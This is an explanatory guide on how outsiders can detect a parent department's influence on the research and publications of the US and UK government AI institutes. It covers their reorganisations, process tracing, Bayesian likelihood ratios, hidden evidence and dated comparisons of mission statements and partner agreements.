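# How to detect a parent ministry's influence on an AI institute's research and publications

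## AI institutes, their parent departments and what counts as influence

An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom founded one in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with similar bodies. The US and UK institutes have the fullest public record.

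Most of AI institutes' work is evaluation, or structured tests of what a model can do. Researchers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or try to bypass its safeguards with prompts. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four areas for early tests: capabilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and the chance that people lose control of a system. In a typical result, the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, found that two leading open-weight models (which anyone can download) performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

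The institutes also develop measurement methods and publish guidance for others who run tests. In November 2026 the US institute asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

Neither institute can order a company to do anything. The UK founding paper states that the institute is "not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Such a body contributes information, so whoever can shape its findings, or keep them from the public, controls most of what it contributes.

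### Where the two institutes sit

An institute's parent department is the department it belongs to and answers to. The US institute's parent is the Department of Commerce, which contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that the institute is a unit of. The institute was created after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

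The UK institute began as a directorate (an internal division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate has no legal identity of its own. Its staff are the department's civil servants, and a minister answers for their work in Parliament.

That arrangement ended in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) said the institute was to move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Two months later, ministers assigned it to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The institute's website still listed it under DSIT that autumn. DSIT is therefore the parent department for nearly all the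 UK evidence from 2023 to mid-2026, and the Cabinet Office is the parent for anything later.

Both institutes have also changed their names, which matters to anyone searching archives.

| Institute | Name | In use from | Parent department |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | AI Safety Institute | late 2023 | Commerce, through NIST |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Commerce, through NIST |
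| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | autumn 2026 | Commerce, through NIST |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | DSIT |
| UK | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | DSIT; the Cabinet Office from July 2026 |

### Why a department's mission can pull against findings

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth and opportunity, which could sometimes bring it into conflict with an evaluator whose priority is safety. Rishi Sunak created DSIT in 2023 with a similar purpose, to help make the UK a "global science and technology superpower by 2030", as Dunlop recalls in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. One of DSIT's junior ministers was responsible for both its AI institute and "AI opportunities", according to the official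 description of the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*.

Both missions are compatible with testing, but tension arises when a finding could do economic or political damage. Suppose an institute learns that a domestic company's best model gives real help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. Publishing this could reduce the company's sales, strengthen the case for regulation and embarrass a minister who has just announced the company's new investment. Officials who promote their own country's technology also have reason to welcome bad results for foreign models. An outsider should therefore look for findings that are too harsh as well as too mild.

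Promoting AI and reporting its risks can conflict in the short term, even if they don't in the long term. Customers will not adopt products they distrust, and DSIT itself wrote in the founding paper that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". Officials who believed this would want bad news early. But an unfavourable report does its damage within weeks, while the gains in trust take years, and ministers seldom stay in post that long.

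In the American case, the promotional aim is now part of the institute's own remit, the official statement of its work. In March 2026, a NIST presentation listed supporting the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" among the institute's focus areas (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and says it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This makes the department's influence harder to detect, because a manager who tones down a report to help adoption may be following the remit without any request from the department.

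Britain's 2026 reorganisation changed the kind of conflict of interest the institute faces. The business department took over AI growth and investment, while the Cabinet Office took over the institute and the job of spreading AI through the civil service. The institute's parent is now less a promoter of the AI industry than one of its large customers. If the institute found that a popular AI assistant leaked confidential files, the bad news would reach the department urging civil servants to use such assistants. The separation from growth policy is incomplete, because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both departments and the Cabinet Office described the new central AI Taskforce as a way to unlock AI's opportunities for growth.

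### Four points at which influence can act

Influence, in the broad sense, is any difference that a parent department's preferences make to what an institute studies, finds and publishes. It can enter a piece of research at four points. To illustrate them, this section uses an invented institute inside an industry ministry. The ministry also promotes a national AI company, Halden, by marketing its chatbot abroad.

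A ministry can influence research earliest through the choice of subjects. For example, researchers might propose to measure whether Halden's chatbot gives worse medical advice to women than to men. If the ministry leaves the project out of the year's plan, it has influenced the institute's research without altering a finding, because the study was never done.

A ministry can also influence the choice of methods. Suppose the institute tests how well a chatbot can hack into a computer network, but leaves all its safety filters on and allows only one attempt at each task. A competent attacker would remove the filters and try a hundred times, so the published score accurately reports the test result but greatly understates what the chatbot can do. There is nearly always an innocent explanation for such a score, because evaluators also underestimate models by accident. DSIT's founding paper called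 this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and listed it as a subject for research.

A parent department can influence how an institute words its results without changing any of the numbers. For example, the researchers might write in their draft, "The chatbot gave novices substantial help in planning an attack," while the published version might read that the chatbot "offered some assistance, much of it available elsewhere".

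The last decision a ministry can influence is whether to release the report. Here the report is finished and correct, but the ministry holds it back until Halden has sold its shares to the public. The closest real event was in June 2026, when, as Transformer reported, the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its assessments of models while testing continued. The reason for that halt is a separate question.

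Influence at each of these points leaves different evidence for outsiders. If a report was held back, they can compare its completion and publication dates. An earlier draft may show the wording before it was softened, and a specialist can criticise a weak method if the institute describes it. If a study never began, only someone who knows what the institute had planned can notice that it is missing.

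### Direction, interference and anticipatory self-censorship

The same gap or delay can come about in ways that deserve very different judgements.

Direction is an open instruction from those in charge about which subjects to work on. UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister's letter from 2025, contains a clear example. The minister wrote "I have therefore instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. The minister had also set up a team in the institute to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

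Interference is changing, delaying or suppressing findings for reasons other than their quality or a stated and plausible need for secrecy. A senior official who sends a report back because the sample was too small is doing a reviewer's job. Some results should stay secret, such as a detailed account of how a model helped with a nerve agent, which would itself be a hazard. But officials have to state a plausible need for secrecy, which would be hard to do for a study of bias in hiring software. If they withhold a report without giving a reason, an outsider cannot yet call it interference or rule it out.

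Anticipatory self-censorship occurs when staff hold work back without being ordered to, because they expect their superiors to dislike it. Suppose Halden's ministry dismisses the institute's director after a critical report. The next spring, a researcher with a promising idea about Halden's chatbot decides to work on something else. No instruction or memo exists that could be leaked or requested, and the researcher may sincerely say that the other topic was more interesting. This is the hardest of the three to prove, and a department can benefit from it without doing anything further.

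People disagree about whether ministerial direction is a problem. Ministers have a strong claim to set a public body's priorities because the money is public, Parliament can question them and voters can remove them. The UK institute has also had ministerial direction from the start. Its original subjects, including bias and effects on democracy, appeared in a paper that the secretary of state presented to Parliament. Anyone who objects to a later minister shortening that list therefore needs a reason beyond the minister's involvement.

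Being close to political leaders also has practical benefits for an institute. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, some people argued that being close to the president could bring the US institute prominence and perhaps money. Distance has not helped it much. Transformer described it as peripheral to the administration's 2026 decisions on export controls for two Anthropic models, although it appears to have tested at least one of the models days before Anthropic took that model offline. The UK institute, which had almost six times the funding and close personal links to the prime minister's office, seemed to have more influence across government.

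Critics of direction by a parent department reply that a technical evaluator differs from an ordinary policy unit because its results are worth little unless outsiders believe them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do such work. Transformer argued for writing the US institute's tasks into law so that an administration could not easily change them or abolish the body. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do this and order a study of moving the institute out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. Such a move would replace one department's mission with another's, and a defence ministry has its own reasons to keep findings quiet.

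Removing a subject from an institute's agenda prevents every finding the institute might have made about it, so a determined minister could achieve much of what suppressing findings would achieve by directing which subjects it studies. The defence of such direction is that it is open, so legislators and journalists can contest it. That defence fails if a minister cancels a study because its early results look bad. Such an order is interference, even if the minister calls it a change of priorities.

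### Pressure from elsewhere

Outsiders can easily mistake someone else's influence, such as an AI company's, for the parent department's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill. The US institute's access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI likewise began with voluntary agreements, signed in August 2024. Either institute might soften a sentence to secure access to the next model, without any official in the parent department knowing.

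Security agencies mostly exert pressure through secrecy. The US institute works with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on its evaluations. A 2025 statement to the UK Parliament named the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the UK institute's partners. If a report on cyber-attacks stays unpublished, one of these agencies may have asked the institute to withhold it.

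Legislators control budgets and tend to push for more disclosure. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the US institute had stopped publishing its reports on models. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee, complained to the UK institute's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay could equally reflect reluctance to face questions or disorder, since the request dated from July, when the government abolished the institute's department.

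The influence of a president's or prime minister's office is the hardest to tell apart from the department's. The Commerce Department formally decided to block the two Anthropic models, but according to Transformer the decision resulted from a struggle among people the president listens to, in which the commerce secretary seems to have had less influence than the treasury secretary or the White House chief of staff. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that officials at the US institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In the UK, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the institute's directors wrote directly to the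 prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). By then the institute's parent department and the prime minister's office had largely merged, so UK evidence from after July 2026 can seldom show which of the two was responsible.

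## How to tell departmental influence from other causes

An outsider who suspects a parent department of shaping an institute's work has one institute to study and perhaps a few dozen documents. They cannot compare it with an identical institute that had no parent department over the same years. Political scientists have the same difficulty when they ask why one government passed a tax reform, and many use a method called process tracing. They list several explanations for the outcome, then check which best fits the detailed evidence of how it came about.

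Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, noted that process tracing had few guidelines and wrote a checklist for it. A version for AI institutes has five steps: fix the baseline, date the political event, write down the rival explanations, choose comparison institutes, and then grade the evidence. The order matters because people who have already seen the results tend to pick whichever explanation fits those results.

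### The five steps

In the earlier invented example, the institute's ministry markets the chatbot made by Halden, a national AI company. A new minister takes office in March, and by autumn the institute is publishing fewer critical reports.

The baseline is what the institute said, studied and published before the change. It should cover at least a year, to include ordinary quiet spells. If the institute had its busiest winter ever just before the minister arrived, the following months would look like a collapse compared with that winter alone, whoever was in charge. The investigator should also save copies of web pages at this stage, since the institute may edit them later.

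Dating the event is difficult because its effects can start early or late. If newspapers named the new minister as the likely choice in January, staff could have started holding work back then, so the baseline should end in January. Effects can come late because projects that began under the old minister keep producing reports for months. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) describes such a delay at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. The senators who oversaw the FTC turned against its consumer cases in the late 1970s, but it had too many cases under way to change course at once.

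It helps to write down in advance how soon a response ought to appear, because a minister can stop a finished report within a day, but a new research agenda takes months to show in publications. Timing can also rule out an explanation. If the institute cut a chapter in February and the minister's office first heard of the report in April, the office did not order the cut. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* describes such checks, which methodologists call hoop tests. An explanation has to pass them to survive, though passing does little to prove it.

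The rival explanations must be specific. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, warn against testing a theory only against the claim that it is false. In their example, police find murder suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Nobody can judge how surprising the glove would be if A were innocent without knowing who else might be guilty. The same applies to judging how surprising a late report would be without ministry influence, which requires naming the other things that make reports late.

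Collier (2019) points out that rival explanations can also be true together. A minister who dislikes an institute's work may cut its budget, in which case politics and lack of money both explain the missing reports. Fairfield and Charman recommend listing each combination as a separate explanation: mainly politics, mainly lack of money, or both about equally. If a new explanation turns up partway through the analysis, they advise starting again with the longer list.

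Comparison institutes help show what would probably have happened without the ministry's influence. Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, compared US agencies under one president. In 2018, scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Fish and Wildlife Service reported more political interference than in earlier years, but the survey found no similar rise at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Food and Drug Administration. General pessimism among federal scientists would have raised the figures at all four agencies, so the cause was probably specific to the environmental agencies.

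The best comparison for an AI institute is usually a foreign body that does similar tests under a different government. The two are seldom fully independent, because institutes test models jointly and copy each other's methods, and a political change in Washington can alter what ministers in London ask for. If the comparison institute was also affected by the event, the two will look alike and the investigator will underestimate the influence. It therefore helps to use two or three comparisons, including a university group or a non-profit evaluator that answers to no minister.

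### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the main alternative explanations, including pressure from AI companies, which an outsider could mistake for pressure from the department. Most of these explanations can account for a fall in critical reports, but they differ on what should have stayed the same, so the last column is often the more useful.

| Explanation | What should change | What should not |
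|---|---|---|
| The department's own mission | Work leans towards industry and competitiveness | The lean, which persists under every government |
| An administration's politics | Subjects and tone break after elections or reshuffles | The work between those dates |
| Security secrecy | Less appears on dangerous capabilities | Work on bias |
| Budget or staff losses | Less of everything appears | The mix of subjects, roughly |
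| Changes in the science | Comparison institutes shift in similar ways | The work of institutes in other fields |
| Pressure from AI companies | Reports go easier on firms that grant early access | Reports on open-weight models, which need no permission |

The influence of a department's own mission is the hardest of these to detect with a before-and-after comparison, because it is already present in the baseline. If Halden's ministry has promoted industry since the institute opened, the institute's reports may have been mild all along, and a change of government will not change them. The only way to detect a constant bias is to compare the institute with one that has a different kind of parent. Even then, the difference may come from staff or methods, so the investigator should look for a case in which both institutes tested the same model.

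Departments do sometimes influence research to defend their own policies. In 2017 a Dutch current affairs programme reported that senior justice officials had interfered with research into the ministry's soft drugs policy by the WODC, a formally independent research centre inside the ministry. The minister ordered an inquiry. *Policy research under pressure*, which draws on that inquiry, concluded that officials put pressure on the centre's researchers at every stage, from design to publication. It treats influence over the topic and the question as proper, and influence over the method or the conclusions as undue, which is roughly the distinction between direction and interference.

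The natural test for the influence of an administration's politics is whether the work changes with the people in charge. Weingast and Moran applied this test to the FTC. Congress seldom held hearings about the agency, which many scholars took as a sign that Congress had little control over it. Weingast and Moran argued that a well-controlled agency would also need few hearings, so they looked at the agency's cases instead. To measure what the senators on its oversight subcommittee wanted, they used a liberal pressure group's scores, which predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer credit law, and a smaller share under older laws such as those on textile labels, when the subcommittee's scores were higher.

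That is evidence of political control without any visible order, but the same public enthusiasm for consumer protection could have influenced both the senators and the agency's lawyers. The estimates also stop in 1976, just before the subcommittee's membership changed almost completely, so they don't test Weingast and Moran's prediction that consumer cases would fall sharply. An AI institute a few years old has had too few changes of leadership for this kind of statistical analysis. The reasoning still applies, though, and an investigator who finds few interventions should also check whether the institute's choices change with the minister's preferences.

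The number of recorded incidents can change sharply after an election. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* counts 98 "attacks on science" in the eight years of George W. Bush's presidency, 19 under Barack Obama and 206 in Donald Trump's first four years. But the group campaigns on the subject and can count only the cases it knows about. Some of the difference may reflect how hard people looked for cases and how willing officials were to talk to reporters under each president.

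A real need for secrecy should affect only reports that contain hazardous information. If a report on nerve agents and a report on bias in hiring software disappear in the same month, that need cannot fully explain it. If only the nerve agent report disappears, there may have been a good reason to withhold it, or a minister may have used secrecy as a pretext because the model it covered came from a favoured company. Checking whether the institute still publishes comparable results about foreign models, with the hazardous details removed, can help distinguish between the two.

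A shortage of money or people should reduce work on every subject, though not evenly. Managers who lose a third of their staff protect the work they value most, and a single departure can end work on a subject if one person was running it. The investigator should find out who left and when. If work on a subject stops a month after its only specialist resigns, the resignation is enough to explain it, unless the specialist resigned because of the minister.

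Of the other possible causes, changes in the science are the easiest for someone outside the field to overlook. If models become able to do day-long software jobs, every evaluator has a reason to drop its old question-and-answer tests, and an institute that drops them looks as if it has abandoned a subject. If the science is the cause, comparison institutes should drop them too within a year or so. If they don't, the investigator should ask the institute's researchers whether there was a technical reason before assuming there wasn't.

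### A ladder of evidence

Evidence deserves more weight the harder it is to explain without influence. By that standard, the usual order from strongest to weakest is a published instruction, internal documents, testimony under oath, named witnesses, several anonymous sources, and a pattern in outputs alone.

A published instruction proves that a minister tried to direct an institute's work, but published instructions are unlikely to reveal suppression, because a minister who wants to suppress a finding has every reason not to publish the order. Nor does an instruction prove that the work changed as a result. Ministers sometimes order what an institute was going to do anyway, and staff sometimes carry out an order slowly or in name only. The British minister's 2025 letter to the UK institute proves what the minister wanted, but only a comparison with the baseline can show whether the work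 changed.

Internal documents come next because officials wrote them before they knew outsiders would ask. The University of Groningen's *De politiek bestuurlijke sensitiviteit van het WODC* reports that officials in the Dutch affair wrote in emails that "steering is required". Such an email proves that officials tried to influence the research, but they may have failed. In the inquiry's survey, 60.9 percent of the centre's researchers said officials had failed to influence their work because the researchers refused to change their reports.

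Documents can also be worded so politely that their intent is unclear. *Policy research under pressure* found that officials seldom asked for a different conclusion and more often suggested that researchers review a report for "methodological reasons". Good reviewers use the same wording, so the reader has to judge whether the methodological point was sound. Whoever releases the documents may also have left out messages needed to understand the rest.

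Testimony under oath has two advantages over an ordinary interview: a witness who lies risks prosecution, and the questioner can press the witness on vague answers. But a truthful witness can still mislead. An official who says "I never told anyone to change the report" may have told the director that the timing was unfortunate. Senior officials may also not know what their deputies said.

Named witnesses put their reputations at risk, and others can check whether they were present. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating testimony as the fact that a particular person said something, then asking how likely that person would be to say it under each explanation. An institute director sacked by the minister might allege interference whether or not it happened, so the allegation is only weak evidence of it. A current manager who admits softening a report gains nothing by it and is much more believable.

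People also judge themselves more kindly than their colleagues. In the Dutch survey, only 3 percent of the centre's researchers said they had changed results for policy reasons, while 9.7 percent of the outside experts who had sat on supervisory committees and 9 percent of external researchers said they had seen the centre's researchers do so. The figures are not strictly comparable, since several witnesses may have had the same case in mind, but one would expect a gap in this direction if researchers were protecting their self-image.

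Readers can't judge the motives of anonymous sources or tell whether their accounts are independent. Three sources may all have heard the story from one colleague, and some may want a scandal because it would help move the institute to another department. A careful reporter will say how each source knew. A story in which two people separately describe seeing the same memo deserves more trust than one that cites five people "familiar with the matter".

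A pattern in outputs alone ranks last because every explanation in the table can produce some version of it. An institute that publishes a dozen reports a year also provides little data, so any counts need tests designed for small samples. Patterns are most useful for deciding where to look for evidence higher on the ladder.

The ladder of evidence types is only a starting point. Fairfield and Charman object to sorting evidence by type at all, because what matters is how well a particular item distinguishes between the rival explanations. If an anonymous source supplies the exact wording of a deleted paragraph and a later leak confirms it, that can outweigh an hour of evasive testimony under oath.

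### Putting numbers on the evidence

The likelihood ratio expresses that separating power as a number. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if influence occurred, divided by the probability of seeing it if influence did not occur. To use it, the investigator turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, Halden's institute usually publishes within two months of finishing a report, but a critical one about Halden's chatbot comes out five months late, after the company has sold shares to the public. Before hearing of the delay, an investigator put the probability that the ministry interfered at 0.3, which gives odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. The investigator thinks a delay like this has a probability of 0.6 if the ministry interfered and 0.2 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The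 new odds are 0.43 × 3, or about 1.29, which gives a probability of 1.29 ÷ 2.29, or about 0.56.

Suppose 100 institutes each produce a report. The ministry interferes in 30 of the reports, and 18 of those come out late. Of the other 70, 14 also come out late. A delay therefore raises the probability of interference from 30 percent to 56 percent (18 of 32 late reports), but accusing the ministry of interference whenever a report is late would still be wrong in 14 of those 32 cases.

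Splitting up the 70 innocent cases shows why each alternative explanation should be specified separately. Suppose 20 of these institutes are badly short of staff, and half of their reports come out late. The other 50 have ordinary reviews, and only 4 of their reports are late. A delay is then 7.5 times as probable under interference as under ordinary review, but only 1.2 times as probable as under a staff shortage. The delay therefore nearly rules out ordinary review as the explanation but does almost nothing to rule out a staff shortage. The next step is to check whether the institute's other reports were late too, because a staff shortage would delay them all.

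Evidence can be consistent with a ministry's influence and still make it less likely. Suppose the institute's output falls by half in every subject. A hostile minister could cause that but would more often target particular subjects, whereas a budget cut would usually affect all subjects similarly. The fall therefore makes a budget cut a more likely explanation and political influence a less likely one.

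The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. With the same late report, someone who started at 0.1 would end at 0.25, and someone who started at 0.5 would end at 0.75. Surveys give some idea of where to start. In the Dutch survey, 29.4 percent of the centre's researchers had experienced unwanted influence from justice officials in the previous two years. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* found that 18 percent of the health trial authors it surveyed reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress the trial's findings. Neither figure transfers directly to an AI institute, because the Dutch survey counts people rather than reports and includes pressure that failed, and the other survey covers funders of outside research.

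To get around the difficulty, Fairfield and Charman suggest either repeating the calculation with several starting values or publishing only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own starting values. They also prefer to express ratios in decibels, as engineers do for sound, because people judge large differences better on that scale. Each factor of ten adds 10 decibels. They treat about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive, whereas the late report's ratio of 3 is less than 5 decibels.

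The numbers in such a calculation are judgements, and Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that they involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". I would not trust a second decimal place in any of them, whether the calculation was mine or somebody else's.

The exercise is still useful for finding where two people disagree. If one ends at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, comparing their inputs may show that they differ only on how often the institute's reports are late for innocent reasons, which they can settle using the baseline.

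### Two signs of one order

Suppose the investigator then learns that the institute cancelled a public talk about the Halden report. Taken alone, a cancelled talk might be three times as probable with interference as without it. Multiplying this ratio by the earlier one is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both with interference and without it. In that case the combined ratio would be 9, which would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.79.

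Counting the cancelled talk as further evidence of interference would be a mistake, because the report's delay made the cancellation nearly certain whatever the cause. The institute would have cancelled a talk about an unpublished report whether the minister's office had ordered it to hold the report or two researchers had left. If the probability of cancellation, given the delay, is 0.9 with interference and 0.9 without, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of interference stays at 0.56.

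The general rule, which Fairfield and Charman derive from the basic laws of probability, is to ask how probable each new item is given the explanation and everything already counted:

P(delay and cancellation | influence) = P(delay | influence) × P(cancellation | delay, influence)

Each rival explanation needs the same calculation. Suppose an informant tells a researcher a story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The informant may have read the article, in which case the two accounts together are little more evidence than one. News coverage of AI institutes constantly raises this problem, because ten articles about a withheld report may all rest on one original story.

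A second sign adds strong evidence when a single order would not automatically produce both signs. If the institute also removed Halden's name from an unrelated report on fraud, a staff shortage would not explain the removal, so the investigator could give it almost full weight.

### Evidence that never comes to light

Investigators rarely see a fair sample of what happened, although everything so far assumes that they do. Dramatic cases are more likely to leak. An employee may risk a career to expose a deleted chapter but is unlikely to do so over a softened adjective, and an editor would not print that story anyway. The public record therefore overrepresents blunt orders relative to gradual pressure. The Dutch ministry's agreement with its research centre banned direct orders to change findings, and the inquiry found that influence usually took subtler forms, such as inviting a junior researcher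 to a personal meeting with a senior director, so a search for orders alone would have missed most of it.

A lack of official complaints is poor evidence that no interference occurred. *Scientific Integrity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined four federal health agencies, none of which could identify any formal internal allegation of political interference from 2010 to 2021. GAO then interviewed 16 employees at three of the agencies and opened a confidential hotline. Employees at all three said they had seen what they believed was interference but had not reported it. Some feared retaliation, some did not know how to report it, and some assumed their leaders already knew. GAO did not verify the incidents, so its findings do not show how common interference was.

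When researchers censor themselves, there may be no ministry order to find. *Policy research under pressure* uses the term "docility" for a similar habit, which may come from the hope of another contract. Surveys can detect some self-censorship. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) found that 20 percent of US researchers had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The figure was 29 percent in states with laws on "divisive concepts" or similar. In a SciOPS survey about changes since January 2025, 55 percent of US academic scientists reported editing keywords in research proposals. Academics who apply for grants are in a different position from civil servants, but these edits suggest that searching an institute's publications for words such as "bias" can mislead, because the word can disappear while the work continues under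 another name.

Surveys also tend to miss the researchers under the most pressure. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* found researchers to survey through published trials, so it could not reach anyone whose trial a funder had suppressed completely. Only half of those contacted replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 59 percent, depending on what happened to the rest. Goldman and colleagues sent their questionnaire to more than 63,000 federal scientists, but leaders at several agencies discouraged staff from answering or told them not to, according to PsyPost's *Federal scientists feel scientific integrity has dropped under the Trump administration*.

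The Dutch inquiry dealt with this by combining methods with different weaknesses. Its hotline drew 17 people, who were likely to be the most aggrieved, so the investigators also interviewed 19 others, surveyed 673 researchers, officials and committee members, and read several hundred emails about four disputed studies. An outsider without a minister's authority cannot do all that, but can approach former staff who have not complained in public. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend asking interviewees directly about the rival explanations, so that the questions don't lead them towards the one the investigator favours.

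Investigators also create a selection problem when they pick a case because it looks suspicious. Suppose that 8 percent of an honest institute's reports come out very late. Among 20 reports, the chance that at least one is very late is about 81 percent. An investigator who reads all 20 and builds a case around a late one is therefore relying on something that would turn up at most honest institutes. Investigators can avoid this problem by listing every report, including the punctual ones, and saying how many they checked.

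Finding no evidence of an order counts more strongly against interference when the search was likely to find one. Suppose the earlier investigator, who starts with a 0.3 probability of interference, searches for a year and finds no sign of an order. If the country has strong disclosure laws and the search would have exposed a real order four times out of five, the probability of interference falls to about 0.08. If officials can refuse most requests and the search would have exposed a real order only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 0.28.

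## Comparing mission statements and partner agreements before and after political changes

Governments publish some of their instructions about what an institute should work on, in mission statements, ministers' letters and contracts with research partners. An outsider without a source in the institute can compare the versions from before and after an election or reshuffle to see which subjects those in charge added or removed.

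### Dated copies and a table of changes

A web page is a poor record of what it used to say. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page about AI, dates from June 2017 but almost certainly had another title then. Staff edited it on 30 September 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NASA must also have retitled Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), its introduction to AI, after the order. NIST has also added a line to an old press release from the AI Safety Institute, explaining that the commerce secretary re-established the body as CAISI in June 2025. The line helps readers, but it shows that NIST edits its old releases.

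An investigator therefore needs a dated copy of each version. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public collection of saved web pages, holds many, and anyone can ask it to save the current version of a page. Documents with a fixed form are even better. NIST announced its AI research consortium in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in November 2023 and expanded it through another notice in May 2026. Nobody can quietly edit either notice. The UK institute's founding document is a numbered paper presented to Parliament. DSIT updated the web version in January 2024, so the printed version is the safer baseline.

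Date stamps in a page's code can help to date an edit, but the code is not always reliable. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the White House's official page for the September order, has a summary in its code that belongs to a proclamation about National Adoption Month from the year before.

A file comparison program can mark every word that differs between two dated copies. The investigator lists the deletions and additions, then records who issued the change and who ordered it.

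| Date | Text | Removed | Added | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK institute's name and remit | "Safety"; bias | "Security"; a criminal misuse team | The secretary of state at DSIT |
| March 2025 | US consortium agreement | "AI safety", "responsible AI", "AI fairness" | "Reducing ideological bias" | NIST, after a presidential order |
| June 2025 | US institute's name and remit | "Safety" | "Standards and Innovation" | The commerce secretary, at the president's direction |
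| July 2025 | NIST's risk framework (ordered, not yet done) | Misinformation, diversity, climate change | Nothing | The White House |
| May 2026 | US consortium's name and aims | "Safety Institute" | Innovation and adoption | NIST, citing White House policy |
| September 2026 | Federal documents generally | "Artificial intelligence" | "Super intelligence" | The president |

As the last column shows, every American change in the table can be traced to the White House, so these texts are better evidence of an administration's politics than of the Commerce Department's own mission. In Britain, a departmental minister made the change and announced it in person.

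A change to a mission statement or partner agreement does not show what happened to the research. Suppose the ministry that promotes Halden's chatbot removes "medical advice" from its institute's remit. The same deletion would have no immediate effect if the institute had finished its only medical project a month earlier, but would end a study if three researchers were halfway through one.

### The consortium agreement of March 2025

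NIST's research consortium had more than 280 members at its height, including companies and universities. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share work. In early March 2025, NIST sent members a new version of the agreement, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

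EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a reprint of a report by the magazine Wired, details the edits. NIST deleted the three terms in the table from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped the development of tools for "authenticating content and tracking its provenance" and for "labeling synthetic content", which help people recognise deepfakes. In the new version, NIST asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

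Smith (2025), writing for Tech Policy Press, pointed out that the new phrases echo a January executive order that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". "Human flourishing" appeared earlier, in the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which The National quotes as promising AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". NIST's scientists are very unlikely to have arrived at the same phrases independently within weeks of the inauguration. The borrowed wording is therefore much stronger evidence of political direction than the deletions are, since a technical committee might have removed "responsible AI" because it was too vague to list as a skill.

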